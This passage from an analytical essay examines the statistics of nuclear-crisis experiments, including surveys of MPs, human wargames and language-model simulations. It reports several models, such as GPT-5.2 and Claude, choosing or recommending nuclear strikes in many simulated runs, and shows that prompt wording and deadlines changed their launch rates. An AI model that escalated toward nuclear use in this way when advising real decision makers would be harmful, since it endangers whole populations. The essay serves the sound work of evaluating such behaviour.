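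Comparing the MPs with the first survey is not quite fair, because the MPs read a milder text from the second survey, which had about 1,060 members of the public in February 2024. Schwartz and Horowitz had removed the sentences stating that Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because they thought the original wording made an effect too easy to find. Some of the gap between the public and the MPs may therefore come from the wording.

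The significant result in the second row is less secure than it looks, because its p-value of about 0.04 may come from a one-sided test. According to the note to the published table, the p-values test whether differences are greater than zero. If so, a two-sided test would give about 0.08, though a one-sided test is defensible because Schwartz and Horowitz had preregistered the direction. When the MPs are divided into supporters and everyone else, their willingness to cross the red line falls by nine points, with a p-value of about 0.01.

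### Why every MP read every version

In the public surveys, each respondent read the vague threat and only one of the explicit ones. Schwartz and Horowitz used a within-subject design for the MPs, showing each of them both explicit threats in random order, to get more statistical power from a small sample.

Because each MP's general outlook largely cancels out, the standard error falls to

SD × √(2 × (1 − r) / n)

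where n is the number of people and r is the correlation between their two answers. If 58 MPs had read one explicit threat and 59 the other, a simple comparison of the two groups could have detected an effect of about 0.52 SD with 80 percent power. With all 117 reading both, the figure is about 0.26 SD if r is 0.5 and 0.16 SD if r is 0.8.

Schwartz and Horowitz cite research by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, who ran the same survey experiments with and without repeated questions. Repeating questions lowered standard errors by 20 to 58 percent, which is equivalent to having 1.6 to 5.7 times as many participants.

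Repeated questions can also bias the answers, however. Participants may guess the hypothesis, but this seems to be a minor problem, since another study that Schwartz and Horowitz cite found that telling participants the hypothesis barely changed the results. Participants may also repeat their first answer to appear consistent. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that this pressure would work against their predictions, which makes their significant results more convincing. It makes the null results less convincing, because an MP who had just written "40 percent" might have written it again to avoid looking indecisive. The MPs did change other answers, so they cannot all have been doing this. Because the order was random, the researchers could also compare only the first explicit threat that each MP read. This would remove the pressure to match an answer about the other explicit threat, but it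 would also lose much of the statistical power.

The small number of MPs is also slightly less of a problem if the question is only what current MPs think. The survey reached 18 percent of the 650 members of the House of Commons, so the usual correction for sampling from a small population narrows the interval by about a tenth. But people who worry about AI and escalation are usually interested in leaders in general, including future ones and those of other countries, and the correction does not apply to that larger group.

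### Significant in one group and not in another

In the first survey, automation raised the public's estimate of the chance of an accidental launch by over 13 points. It raised MPs' estimate by 1.61 points, which was not statistically significant. Schwartz and Horowitz write that members of the public, but not policymakers, think automation makes accidents more likely, and suggest that policymakers may have more faith in the testing such a system would undergo.

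A researcher should test whether two groups differ before explaining the difference. Gelman and Stern made this point in their 2006 paper *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" Is Not Itself Statistically Significant*. In their example, two studies estimate effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first estimate is clearly significant and the second is not. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of about 14, so the two studies give little reason to think that the effects differ.

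In the British surveys, the public in the second survey and the MPs in the third read the same wording. Automation made the MPs significantly more reluctant to cross the red line. Among the public, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. These two results alone do not show that automated threats intimidate politicians and not voters. Suppose the public's increase was 0.10 points on the seven-point scale, with a standard error of 0.11. The MPs' increase was 0.18, with a standard error of about 0.1. The difference between the groups would then be 0.08, with a standard error of about 0.15, which is no evidence of a difference.

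A direct test would probably find a difference in the effects on the perceived chance of nuclear use. The effects in the first survey and among MPs differ by nearly 12 points, which is about four standard errors if the public's answers had a standard deviation of 30 points. The first survey's stronger wording could have caused some of this gap, so the second survey would again be the better comparison.

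The same mistake is easy to make with the Stanford results. In the version with 107 experts, Lamparth and colleagues list an effect of weapon accuracy for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but none for the humans. Each model played 80 games, but only 21 human teams played. If accuracy had shifted the rate at which both humans and models chose an action by 40 percentage points, the models' results would have been statistically significant about 95 percent of the time and the humans' about 45 percent. The table could easily have shown "Effect" for the models and "No Effect" for the humans even if they responded identically.

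### Do leaders respond like everyone else?

If elites and the public respond to experiments in the same way, researchers can study crises with large, cheap samples of ordinary citizens. The main evidence that they do is a 2022 study by Joshua Kertzer, who collected 162 treatment effects from experiments run on both political elites and the public. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, over 98 percent of the effects did not differ in sign between the two groups and almost 90 percent did not differ in size.

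The second figure is the share of differences that were not significant. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) explain in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* that 39 of the 162 differences were significant before correcting for the number of tests, and 19 were afterward. The remaining 88 percent include cases where the groups responded alike and cases where the samples were too small to tell.

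Guntermann and Lenz excluded placebo treatments and a few other unsuitable cases, which left 139 effects. They pooled similar treatments within the same study to make the estimates more precise. The share of differences that were significant after correction rose from 12 to 23 percent. They still considered Kertzer's result robust because most differences remained non-significant.

They were more troubled that so few treatments had a significant effect, only 28 on the public and 30 on elites. The studies reported a manipulation check for just 13 of the 139 effects. If neither group reacts to a treatment, perhaps because nobody was paying attention, the groups will look alike even if they would respond differently to a treatment that worked. The elites' response differed significantly from the public's in 43 percent of cases where the treatment had a significant effect on the public, and in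 63 percent of cases where it had one on elites.

These higher figures probably overstate the gap, because selecting significant effects favours inflated estimates, and inflated estimates will tend to differ from the other group's estimates. Guntermann and Lenz also acknowledge that the numbers of cases are small, and conclude that researchers need more experiments that succeed in influencing people before anyone can be confident that elites and the public respond alike.

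Elites and the public may differ on nuclear weapons even if they usually agree on other issues. Schwartz and Horowitz note that several studies have found relatively large gaps between the two groups on nuclear questions, which is why they surveyed MPs.

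## Rare outcomes: what it means that no game went nuclear

Whenever a player rates a risk or picks from a menu, the researcher gets a number to compare. But many games end without nuclear use, as every real crisis since 1945 has. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) counts only a handful of crises since then in which nuclear use was even remotely plausible, most famously the one over Cuba. How much readers can learn from a report that no game went nuclear depends on how many games were played, and it is often very little.

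### The rule of three

Suppose that every game has the same probability p of ending in nuclear use, and that the games are independent. One game stays non-nuclear with probability 1 − p, and n games all do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest value of p that is still compatible with seeing no nuclear use, set this probability to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If p were any higher, at least one game would have gone nuclear more than 95 percent of the time. The exact solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Taking logarithms of both sides gives a shortcut, since n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. So

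p ≈ 3/n

Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, for surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the shortcut for more than 30 patients. The table uses the exact formula.

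| Independent games, none nuclear | 95% upper bound on the rate of nuclear use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

An article in Lawfare notes that a game played once represents one possible future, which may not be the most likely one. The first row shows how little such a game can rule out. A nuclear strike in a very short series is just as hard to interpret. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, ran two exercises about a war over Taiwan, and in one of them the Chinese team used a low-yield nuclear weapon against Guam. With nuclear use in one of two exercises, the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 1 to 99 percent.

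The third row would apply to a wargame with 29 players only if they all decided independently. If they sat in four rooms and everyone in each room made the same decision, the researcher would have four independent results, and the bound would be 53 percent.

The bound is a worst case, not an estimate, so it can mislead researchers who compare groups of different sizes. If 30 games with AI and 300 games without it all end without nuclear use, the bounds are about 10 percent and 1 percent. That gap comes entirely from the number of games and is not evidence that AI is ten times as dangerous. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule can produce incoherent assessments when decision makers use it to compare options.

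### Comparing two low rates

The question about AI is usually whether it raises the rate of nuclear use, which is much harder to answer than whether the rate is low. Suppose the true rate is 1 percent without AI and 2 percent with it. For a yes/no outcome, the number of independent games per arm that gives 80 percent power is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

Nearly all of these games would be uninformative on their own. The researcher would be comparing about 23 nuclear outcomes in one arm with about 46 in the other.

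If AI doubled each player's risk of using nuclear weapons from 1 to 2 percent, a game with 14 independent players without AI and 15 with it would still have a 64 percent chance that nobody in either arm used them. If nobody in the arm without AI used them, at least five of the 15 players with AI would have to do so for the difference to be significant by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts.

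Larger rates are easier to tell apart, but doing so still takes more games than most researchers run. The Heritage Foundation (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 simulate a war over Taiwan 100 times per scenario. China used nuclear weapons first in 15 percent of baseline runs and in around 10 percent of runs where the United States had an expanded arsenal. Heritage presented this difference as a deterrent effect, but its p-value is about 0.28. Detecting a difference of this size reliably would take about 680 independent runs per scenario.

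### Why one percentage point matters

An increase from 1 to 2 percent may sound too small to worry about. Suppose that nuclear use in a crisis would kill a million people. The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the loss:

0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 without AI

0.02 × 1,000,000 = 20,000 with AI

So AI adds 10,000 expected deaths per crisis. If AI also raises the share of leaders who order a conventional strike from 40 to 60 percent, and each strike kills 100 people, that adds another 20 expected deaths. An experiment with about 95 players per arm would probably detect the extra conventional strikes. Detecting the change in nuclear risk would take 2,300 games per arm, even though it does 500 times as much harm.

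The figure of a million deaths is a placeholder. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, calls both the likelihood and the consequences of nuclear war highly uncertain. But whatever the loss would be, doubling the probability doubles the expected loss. The risk also accumulates over repeated crises. Over 20 crises, the same doubling would raise the chance of at least one nuclear use from 18 to 33 percent.

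Officials already reason this way. In early 2025, Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, said the United States had been reluctant to send long-range weapons to Ukraine partly because officials feared that the chance of Russian nuclear use might go "from 5 to 15 per cent". Detecting even that tripling would take about 140 independent games per arm.

Putting the rule-of-three bound into the expected-loss calculation would be a mistake. Three games without nuclear use would then imply 630,000 expected deaths and 300 games about 10,000, so the least-studied technology would look the most dangerous. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper bounds to be conservative can backfire in this way, and recommends a Bayesian estimate that draws on all the available information. That estimate still depends on the starting assumption, even when the assumption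 is meant to be neutral. After 29 games without nuclear use, the common assumption that all rates are equally likely gives an average estimate of 3.2 percent. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, favours rates near 0 and 100 percent and gives 1.7 percent, which makes the expected loss only about half as large.

### A wargame in which some teams used nuclear weapons

The cyber-nuclear wargame run by Schneider and colleagues is one of the few experiments with enough human teams to measure a rate of nuclear use. It involved 580 players between 2018 and 2020, at venues including universities, military colleges and a national laboratory. Teams of four to six acted as the cabinet of Our State, a nuclear power. Its equally strong neighbour, Other State, had seized a contested region.

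Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned teams to have an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. An exploit was a cyber weapon that would probably stop Other State from launching its nuclear weapons for a time. A vulnerability meant that Other State had the same kind of weapon against the team. The researchers deliberately made the cyber weapon more powerful than a real one was likely to be, which is a sensible way to make a null result more informative. They reasoned that if even this weapon had no effect, a realistic one would probably not matter much either.

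Each team wrote a response plan by choosing from 16 actions, including putting nuclear forces on alert and launching a nuclear attack. Most teams then played a second, more dangerous scenario, in which Other State invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

| Condition | Teams, scenario 1 | Nuclear alert, scenario 1 | Nuclear use, scenario 1 | Teams, scenario 2 | Nuclear use, scenario 2 |
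|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 30 | 38% | 0% | 26 | 11% |
| Exploit only | 27 | 41% | 0% | 24 | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 30 | 28% | 0% | 23 | 0% |
| Neither | 28 | 28% | 0% | 24 | 0% |

If the researchers had stopped after the first scenario, they could have reported that none of 115 teams used nuclear weapons, which gives an upper bound of 2.6 percent on the rate of nuclear use. In the second scenario, the rate was about 9 percent. The first bound was still valid, but only for crises like the one in the first scenario. A null result from any game that ends before the fighting becomes desperate is limited in the same way.

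The article's main text gives percentages without significance tests. The percentages correspond to about three teams in the first row and five in the second, so about eight of the 50 teams with an exploit used nuclear weapons, compared with none of the 47 without one. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.006. The result fits the hypothesis that confidence in a new weapon makes states more aggressive.

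Narrower comparisons provide much weaker evidence. The comparison between exploit-only teams and teams that had neither gives a p-value just under 0.05, and one fewer nuclear attack would have raised it to 0.11. The difference between 21 and 11 percent could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.46), so the game cannot show whether a vulnerability makes teams with an exploit more cautious.

The abstract also makes the null claim that fear about vulnerabilities creates "no immediate incentives for preemptive nuclear use". Three of the 49 teams with a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, compared with five of the 48 without one. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 17 percentage points lower with a vulnerability to 8 points higher. For the 23 teams with only a vulnerability, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 12 percent on the rate of nuclear use. The counts therefore do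 not rule out a substantial increase. The players' explanations support the claim better than the counts do. No team's plan linked nuclear use to fear about its own systems, and many players with a vulnerability said it had held them back because they doubted that their weapons would work.

If the true rate of nuclear use without an exploit was zero, the game had an 80 percent chance of detecting a rate of about 15 percent with an exploit. Distinguishing a 1 percent rate from a 2 percent rate would take 4,600 games in total, about 40 times as many as Schneider and colleagues ran in two years, so at their pace it would take 80 years.

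### Milder outcomes as substitutes

Because nuclear use is rare in these games, researchers usually measure something more common, such as nuclear alerts, the severity of players' choices or their estimates of the risk. The substitute has to rise and fall with the risk of nuclear use, and a given value has to mean the same thing in both arms.

Nuclear alerts partly meet these conditions in the cyber-nuclear game. In the first scenario, teams with an exploit were more likely to order an alert. The difference was not significant (p ≈ 0.2), but it was in the same direction as the difference in nuclear use in the second scenario. By the second scenario, 81 percent of all teams had ordered an alert, including almost 90 percent of those with an exploit, so the alert rate could not rise much further.

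Teams could also order alerts for different reasons. Some teams with an exploit planned to attack Other State's nuclear forces and ordered an alert to protect their own forces from retaliation. A team without an exploit might order one only as a warning. If AI changed the reason for alerts but not their number, a researcher who counted alerts would find no effect.

The teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to order an alert in the second scenario, and none of them used nuclear weapons. These two measures make vulnerability look harmless or even calming because they leave out the risk of an accidental launch. Some teams with a vulnerability gave lower-level commanders authority to launch, or planned to automate retaliation, so that a cyberattack could not disarm them. Both steps make an accidental nuclear launch more likely, but each scenario lasted only one move, so an accident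 had no time to happen. To detect this kind of danger, AI researchers need to record delegation and automation as separate outcomes.

Severity scales assume that a more severe choice brings a player closer to nuclear war. The Carnegie Endowment study gives reasons to doubt this. In 2024, its researchers asked 36 experts to estimate how likely 12 imaginary crises were to pass successive thresholds, from 100 further deaths to a nuclear attack on a US state. For the same North Korean crisis, one participant was certain that an attack on a US state could come only after every earlier threshold, while another saw a 99.999 percent chance that it would come directly from the initial crisis. If the second participant is right, a scale that measures the intermediate steps would miss almost all the danger. On average, the estimates also implied a 40 to 45 percent chance that an adversary's nuclear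 alert would come before 100 people had died, so even the order of the steps is uncertain.

An advantage of asking people to state the risk of nuclear use is that everyone can answer. But the experts in the Carnegie study disagreed so much that no comparison between types of crisis came close to statistical significance. For one Chinese scenario, their estimates of all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. Suppose that stated probabilities have an SD of two orders of magnitude, so a typical expert's estimate differs from the middle one by a factor of 100. Doubling the risk is a change of 0.3 orders of magnitude, or 0.15 SD, and detecting it would take nearly 700 people per arm. Asking each person about both versions of the scenario would reduce this number considerably.

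A higher stated risk can also make nuclear use less likely. In autumn 2022, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, US intelligence put the chance that Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 50 percent if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. This fear apparently led to a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow against using them. If AI made leaders more afraid of nuclear war and therefore more careful, a study of stated risk would report that AI made crises worse, and the same study might report that AI made crises safer if it made leaders overconfident.

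### When the effect is only in the tail

Whether the average severity of players' choices is a good substitute for counting nuclear strikes depends on whom AI affects. Suppose that severity follows a normal distribution and that the most aggressive 1 percent of leaders order a nuclear strike. If AI makes every leader 0.27 SD more aggressive, that share rises to 2 percent. Detecting the change in average severity would take about 210 players per arm, less than a tenth of the number needed to detect the same change by counting strikes, so a severity scale would be a good substitute in this case.

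But AI might affect only a few leaders. Suppose 100 leaders each choose from a ten-rung ladder on which rung 10 is a nuclear strike. Without AI, one of them chooses it. With AI, a second leader, who would otherwise have chosen rung 5, trusts a false warning and also launches. Nobody else changes. The average rises by 5/100, or 0.05 rungs. If the SD is 2 rungs, the effect is 0.025 SD, and detecting it would take about 25,000 players per arm. Here the average is a much worse measure than a count of nuclear strikes.

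Such an effect could also disappear from the average. If extra information from AI led five of the other 98 leaders to choose one rung lower, the average would be the same with and without AI, even though twice as many leaders launched with it. This is plausible because an early-warning system may help on most days but cause a disaster on a rare one.

Researchers can instead test the share of players above a severe but less extreme threshold, such as attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. This gives them more events to count than nuclear strikes alone, though the same questions about substitutes apply.

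### Do frequencies in games mean anything?

Some wargamers would object to all of these calculations because they do not think the frequency of nuclear use in games estimates its probability in a real war. *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (Cancian, 2025) makes this point about 15 games that CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. China teams used nuclear weapons in seven of them, and three games ended in what *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan* (Cancian and Heginbotham) calls a nuclear holocaust. The players were military commanders, and the designers kept political considerations to a minimum. Cancian notes that real political leaders might use nuclear weapons differently or restrain their commanders.

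The objection is right about absolute rates. The rate of nuclear use was about 47 percent in these games (seven of 15) and 9 percent in the second cyber-nuclear scenario. The difference probably comes mainly from the designers' choices about the crisis and the players' roles, and no number of repeated games would turn either figure into a forecast. But the same objection applies to a series without nuclear use, so 15 games in which no one used nuclear weapons would not show that the real risk is low.

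History is not a much better guide. If there have been ten independent, similar crises since 1945 in which nuclear use was plausible, and none led to it, the 95 percent upper bound on the risk is still 26 percent per crisis. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, recommend wargames for studying rare events because other evidence is scarce. Games can also show why players escalate. In the Taiwan games, for example, the pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when China's invasion was failing.

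Comparisons between arms may be valid even when the absolute rates are not. Suppose that players are five times as willing as real leaders to use nuclear weapons, whether or not AI is involved. An increase from 1 to 2 percent in reality would then appear as an increase from 5 to 10 percent in the game, and the ratio would be correct. Detecting the doubling would also take only about 430 games per arm, instead of 2,300 at the real rates. This is a good reason to choose a severe scenario, as Schneider and colleagues did for their second.

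However, this works only if the game exaggerates nuclear use equally in both arms. A player may accept a machine's advice to launch because nobody will die if the machine is wrong, while a real leader would hesitate. The game would then overstate the effect of AI. It could also understate the effect if the main danger is that AI weakens political leaders' restraint, because a game whose players are military commanders leaves much of that restraint out of both arms.

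## Language models as players: many runs, few independent tests

A language model can play the same crisis thousands of times, which no group of officials will do. League and Dawson note that researchers can run hundreds of these games in hours, while human players need months to complete dozens. Enough runs will show very precisely how a particular model behaves in a particular scenario, which solves the small-sample problem for that narrow question. But readers usually also want to know about other crises and other models.

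Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a board-game crisis against a rival that could not retaliate. With English prompts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 launched in none of 30 runs when the two sides were level, and in 90 percent of runs when its side was far behind. If Touchent had tested only the level version and seen no launches in 3,000 runs, the rule of three would have put the launch rate for that version below 0.1 percent. That would have been correct, but more runs of that version could not have revealed the 90 percent launch rate when Claude's side was far behind.

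### Four sources of variation

Answers vary from run to run because a model picks each word partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Jensen and their colleague Atalan had also run the 2023 CSIS games. The team wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and gave each prompt to eight models five times each. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

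The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the variable a researcher set out to study. Touchent's main finding was that some models launch less often when prompted in Japanese. In a version where its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs and in no Japanese ones. In a follow-up experiment, Touchent added a sentence telling the model which language to reason in. When the model was prompted in English and told to reason in English, launches rose from 40 to 93 percent, although neither the crisis nor the language had changed.

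Results vary between scenarios, as Opus's did, and also between models. In the level version in English, Opus never launched, Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 launched in 33 percent of runs, Sonnet in 93 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in every run.

Repeating a run averages out only the first kind of variation. League and Dawson compare the remaining variation to a butcher's thumb on a scale, where weighing the steak a hundred times gives a very precise but wrong weight.

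### A thousand runs in three scenarios

Suppose a researcher runs one model 1,000 times, with the runs split evenly among three scenarios. The model uses nuclear weapons in 10 percent of runs in the first scenario, 30 percent in the second and 50 percent in the third, for an average of 30 percent. If the researcher treats all 1,000 runs as independent, the 95 percent interval is about 27 to 33 percent.

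That interval describes these three scenarios. If the researcher wants to describe crises of this general kind, the three scenarios are a sample of three. The variance of the average is then

(variance between scenarios + variance within a scenario / runs per scenario) / number of scenarios

The standard deviation between the scenarios is 20 percentage points. With 333 runs in each, the second term is close to zero, so the standard error is 11.6 points, close to 20 / √3. With three values, the interval extends 4.3 standard errors, or 50 points, to each side. The data are compatible with any average rate from zero to 80 percent, and a million runs of the same three scenarios would barely change that range.

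The same budget buys far more precision when the researcher spreads it over more scenarios:

| Scenarios | Runs per scenario | 95% interval around an average of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 333 | ±50 points |
| 30 | About 33 | ±8 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | ±3 points |

This is clustering again, with scenarios in place of rooms. Comparing two conditions within the same scenarios helps, as it does when each player sees both versions of a crisis, but the effect may vary between scenarios. Switching from English to Japanese lowered Sonnet's launch rate by 7 points when its side was losing, 76 points when the sides were level and 40 points when its side was winning. The average drop is 41 points, but if we treat the three versions as a sample of possible crises, the interval extends about 86 points to each side. Three scenarios are therefore too few to establish that Japanese lowers the rate on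 average, although the drop in the level version was far too large to be chance.

The right interval depends on the claim. A ministry that only wants to know how a model responds to three specific contingency plans can use the narrow interval. A researcher who writes that a model "does not escalate in crises" needs the wide one, because that claim also covers crises that weren't tested.

### Error bars for model evaluations

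Researchers who test language models on mathematics or reading comprehension have the same problem and have produced most of the guidance on it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends reporting a standard error with every score and adjusting it when questions come in related groups. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the adjustment tripled the standard error of an Anthropic model's score, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. It added only 10 percent on another reading test, so it is worth calculating for each test.

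Miller also calculated that if questions are marked right or wrong and range evenly in difficulty from impossible to trivial, asking each one six times instead of once cuts the variance of the score by five ninths. Asking infinitely many times would cut it by two thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get more consistent results, unless the lower temperature is what the researcher wants to study. A model that orders a strike in 60 percent of runs at normal temperature may order one in every run at temperature zero, while a rate of 40 percent may fall to zero. The runs agree more, but the differences between scenarios become more extreme, which in one of Miller's examples triples the variance that repetition cannot remove.

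Standard error bars are also unreliable when there are few data points. They assume a bell curve, usually on the basis of the central limit theorem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the resulting intervals are generally much too narrow below a few hundred data points. For example, the usual standard error of a proportion, √(p × (1 − p) / n), is zero for a model that launches in none of 30 runs, although the rule of three allows a launch rate of up to about 10 percent. The paper recommends other methods, including Bayesian ones.

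The most recent of these papers, *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), deals directly with many runs from few sources. It tested a small mathematics model on sets of 100 problems. When the problems came from 100 different templates, the model's score varied from set to set with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When they came from ten templates, with ten variants of each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Ordinary 95 percent intervals were equally wide in both cases, but with ten templates they contained the true score only 51 percent of the time.

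Adjusting the interval afterwards works badly with very few sources, as it does with very few rooms. On a programming benchmark, intervals made by resampling whole sources contained the true value 53 percent of the time with two sources and never with one. Qiu got close to the intended 95 percent by estimating the differences between sources from earlier results on the same kind of problem. Crisis researchers could do the same, since Jensen and colleagues have published every response to their 76 escalation scenarios.

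### The first simulations and a proposed fix

Most of this research starts from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In its simulations, eight copies of one model each led an imaginary nation for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran five models ten times in each of three scenarios: one neutral, one that began with an invasion and one that began with a cyberattack. They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike and reported 95 percent intervals.

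The average score was higher at the end than at the start for every model in every scenario, but most of these rises were not statistically significant. With ten simulations in a group, a rise had to be about as large as the standard deviation between runs to have a good chance of reaching significance, so each null result is weak evidence of stability. Together, the results suggest that scores tended to rise, because if rises and falls had been equally likely, the chance of a rise in all 15 groups would have been about 1 in 33,000.

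GPT-4 never used nuclear weapons, and the results table gives its rate in each scenario as 0.00 ± 0.00 percent. That zero margin of error is misleading, because ten simulations without a nuclear attack are compatible with a true attack rate of up to 26 percent. Rivera and colleagues call their results a proof of concept rather than a comprehensive evaluation, and they warn that the details of their prompts probably affected what the models did.

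A year later, Elbaum and Panter argued in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) that users can easily control the problem. They reran the neutral scenario ten times per treatment with one small model, Mistral-7B. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.33 (48 percent). Asking the model to write down de-escalation strategies before it acted cut the score to 2.76 (57 percent). Both reductions were significant, and Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security are "premature".

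The reductions are good evidence about Mistral-7B in that scenario. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they cannot generalise from one model, but describe it as a hard test because its makers had given it little safety training. It may instead have been an easy test, since a model that starts with a high score has more room to fall. They also did not measure whether the nations still achieved their objectives, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored well.

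Their nuclear result is much weaker. Without treatment, the model took 0.08 nuclear actions per nation per simulation, or about six across all ten runs. With the de-escalation prompt, it took none. This difference is significant if the six actions came from six different runs (p ≈ 0.01), but not if they came from two runs in which a nuclear war broke out (p ≈ 0.47).

### Payne against League and Dawson

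Studies of AI escalation disagree most sharply about whether language models readily use nuclear weapons. Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games, but League and Dawson found none in their first two set-ups.

Payne's players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against itself. The 21 games used seven scenarios. In every turn, both sides chose from the same menu of 30 actions without seeing the other's choice, and the side that chose the more severe action gained territory. A side won if its lead became large enough. Some scenarios added further pressure to escalate. In one, the players were told that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action".

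League and Dawson's players, Red and Blue, could write any move they liked. In the first set-up, they set their own goals, and they avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons, which shifted the balance slightly in its favour, and there was neither war nor nuclear demonstrations. Only the third, which gave Red an explicit objective, led to nuclear use. League and Dawson describe "just a few runs each" and do not name the model.

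A few runs are enough to show that the two designs produce different behaviour. Assuming League and Dawson ran each of their first two set-ups three times, a true nuclear-use rate of 95 percent would have given them about a 1 in 64 million chance of seeing no nuclear use in the six games. But so few runs cannot show why the behaviour differed. Payne's games had a menu and a built-in goal, which League and Dawson's first two set-ups lacked. The models may also have been different.

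Payne's large dataset does not settle the question either. The 329 turns come from 21 games, and each turn depends heavily on the ones before it. Even if the games were independent, 20 out of 21 would give an interval from 76 to nearly 100 percent, and the games involved only three models. In about 650 choices, no model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. If those choices were independent, that would put the rate of concessions below 0.5 percent. But under Payne's rules a concession usually loses territory, so the absence of concessions may reflect the rules more than any reluctance to compromise.

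Payne also reports that deadlines greatly changed GPT-5.2's behavior. It crossed the line for tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. However, no scenario was run both with and without a deadline, and the scenarios with deadlines also described graver threats. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the two effects. Three scenarios had no deadline and four had one. There are only 35 ways to pick three scenarios out of seven, so even a perfect split between the two groups could not give a one-sided p-value below 1/35, or about 0.03, however many games Payne ran.

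### The accident rule

An online essay, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects to the way Payne's game handled accidents. Once a player chose any nuclear action, even a statement that nuclear weapons were under consideration, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the game would replace the choice with an action one to three steps more severe. All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the tournament, and according to the essay, two were accidents.

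Payne's paper confirms this. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one case and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule turned both into attacks on the enemy's capital and cities. Only Gemini chose all-out war. The main text says so several times, but some footnotes describe GPT-5.2 as having chosen it too. The summary table lists all-out war in 14 percent of GPT-5.2's games and none of Claude's, and GPT-5.2's figure includes both accidents.

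The comparison between GPT-5.2 and Claude therefore depends heavily on luck. Claude threatened to destroy the enemy's cities ten times, and an accident of two or three steps would have turned any of those threats into all-out war. If each threat had a 10 percent chance of an accident, and accidents of one, two and three steps were equally likely, there was about a 50 percent chance that at least one threat would have become all-out war. Payne treats Claude's record as evidence that the model had learned a ceiling, but GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war either.

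The essay's objection is less of a problem for the 95 percent figure, because the models chose tactical strikes deliberately in many games. But Payne counts a game as nuclear use if any action reached the level of a tactical strike or higher. Two of the higher steps are threats to destroy cities, so a game could count even if nobody fired a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three such threats that had only a limited effect on territory, because the rules discount them until someone has used a nuclear weapon. If these threats came in three separate games and no strike followed in any of them, the share would fall to 17 of 21 games, or 81 percent. Accidents could also have raised a lesser threat to the level that counts as nuclear use. Payne has published the full results, so anyone could recount the games using only deliberate strikes.

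The count also depends on whether the unit is a game or a turn. In a 20-turn game, each player has 20 chances to use a nuclear weapon. According to the essay's reading of Payne's charts, even the most aggressive model chose an action at or above the tactical nuclear level in at most 11 percent of its turns.

### GPT-5.2 in three studies

Payne, Jensen and colleagues, and Touchent all tested GPT-5.2, so comparing their results gives a rough check on whether its behaviour comes from the model or from the game.

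| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it reached nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Win territory from a rival nuclear power | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | The same, before time runs out | 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
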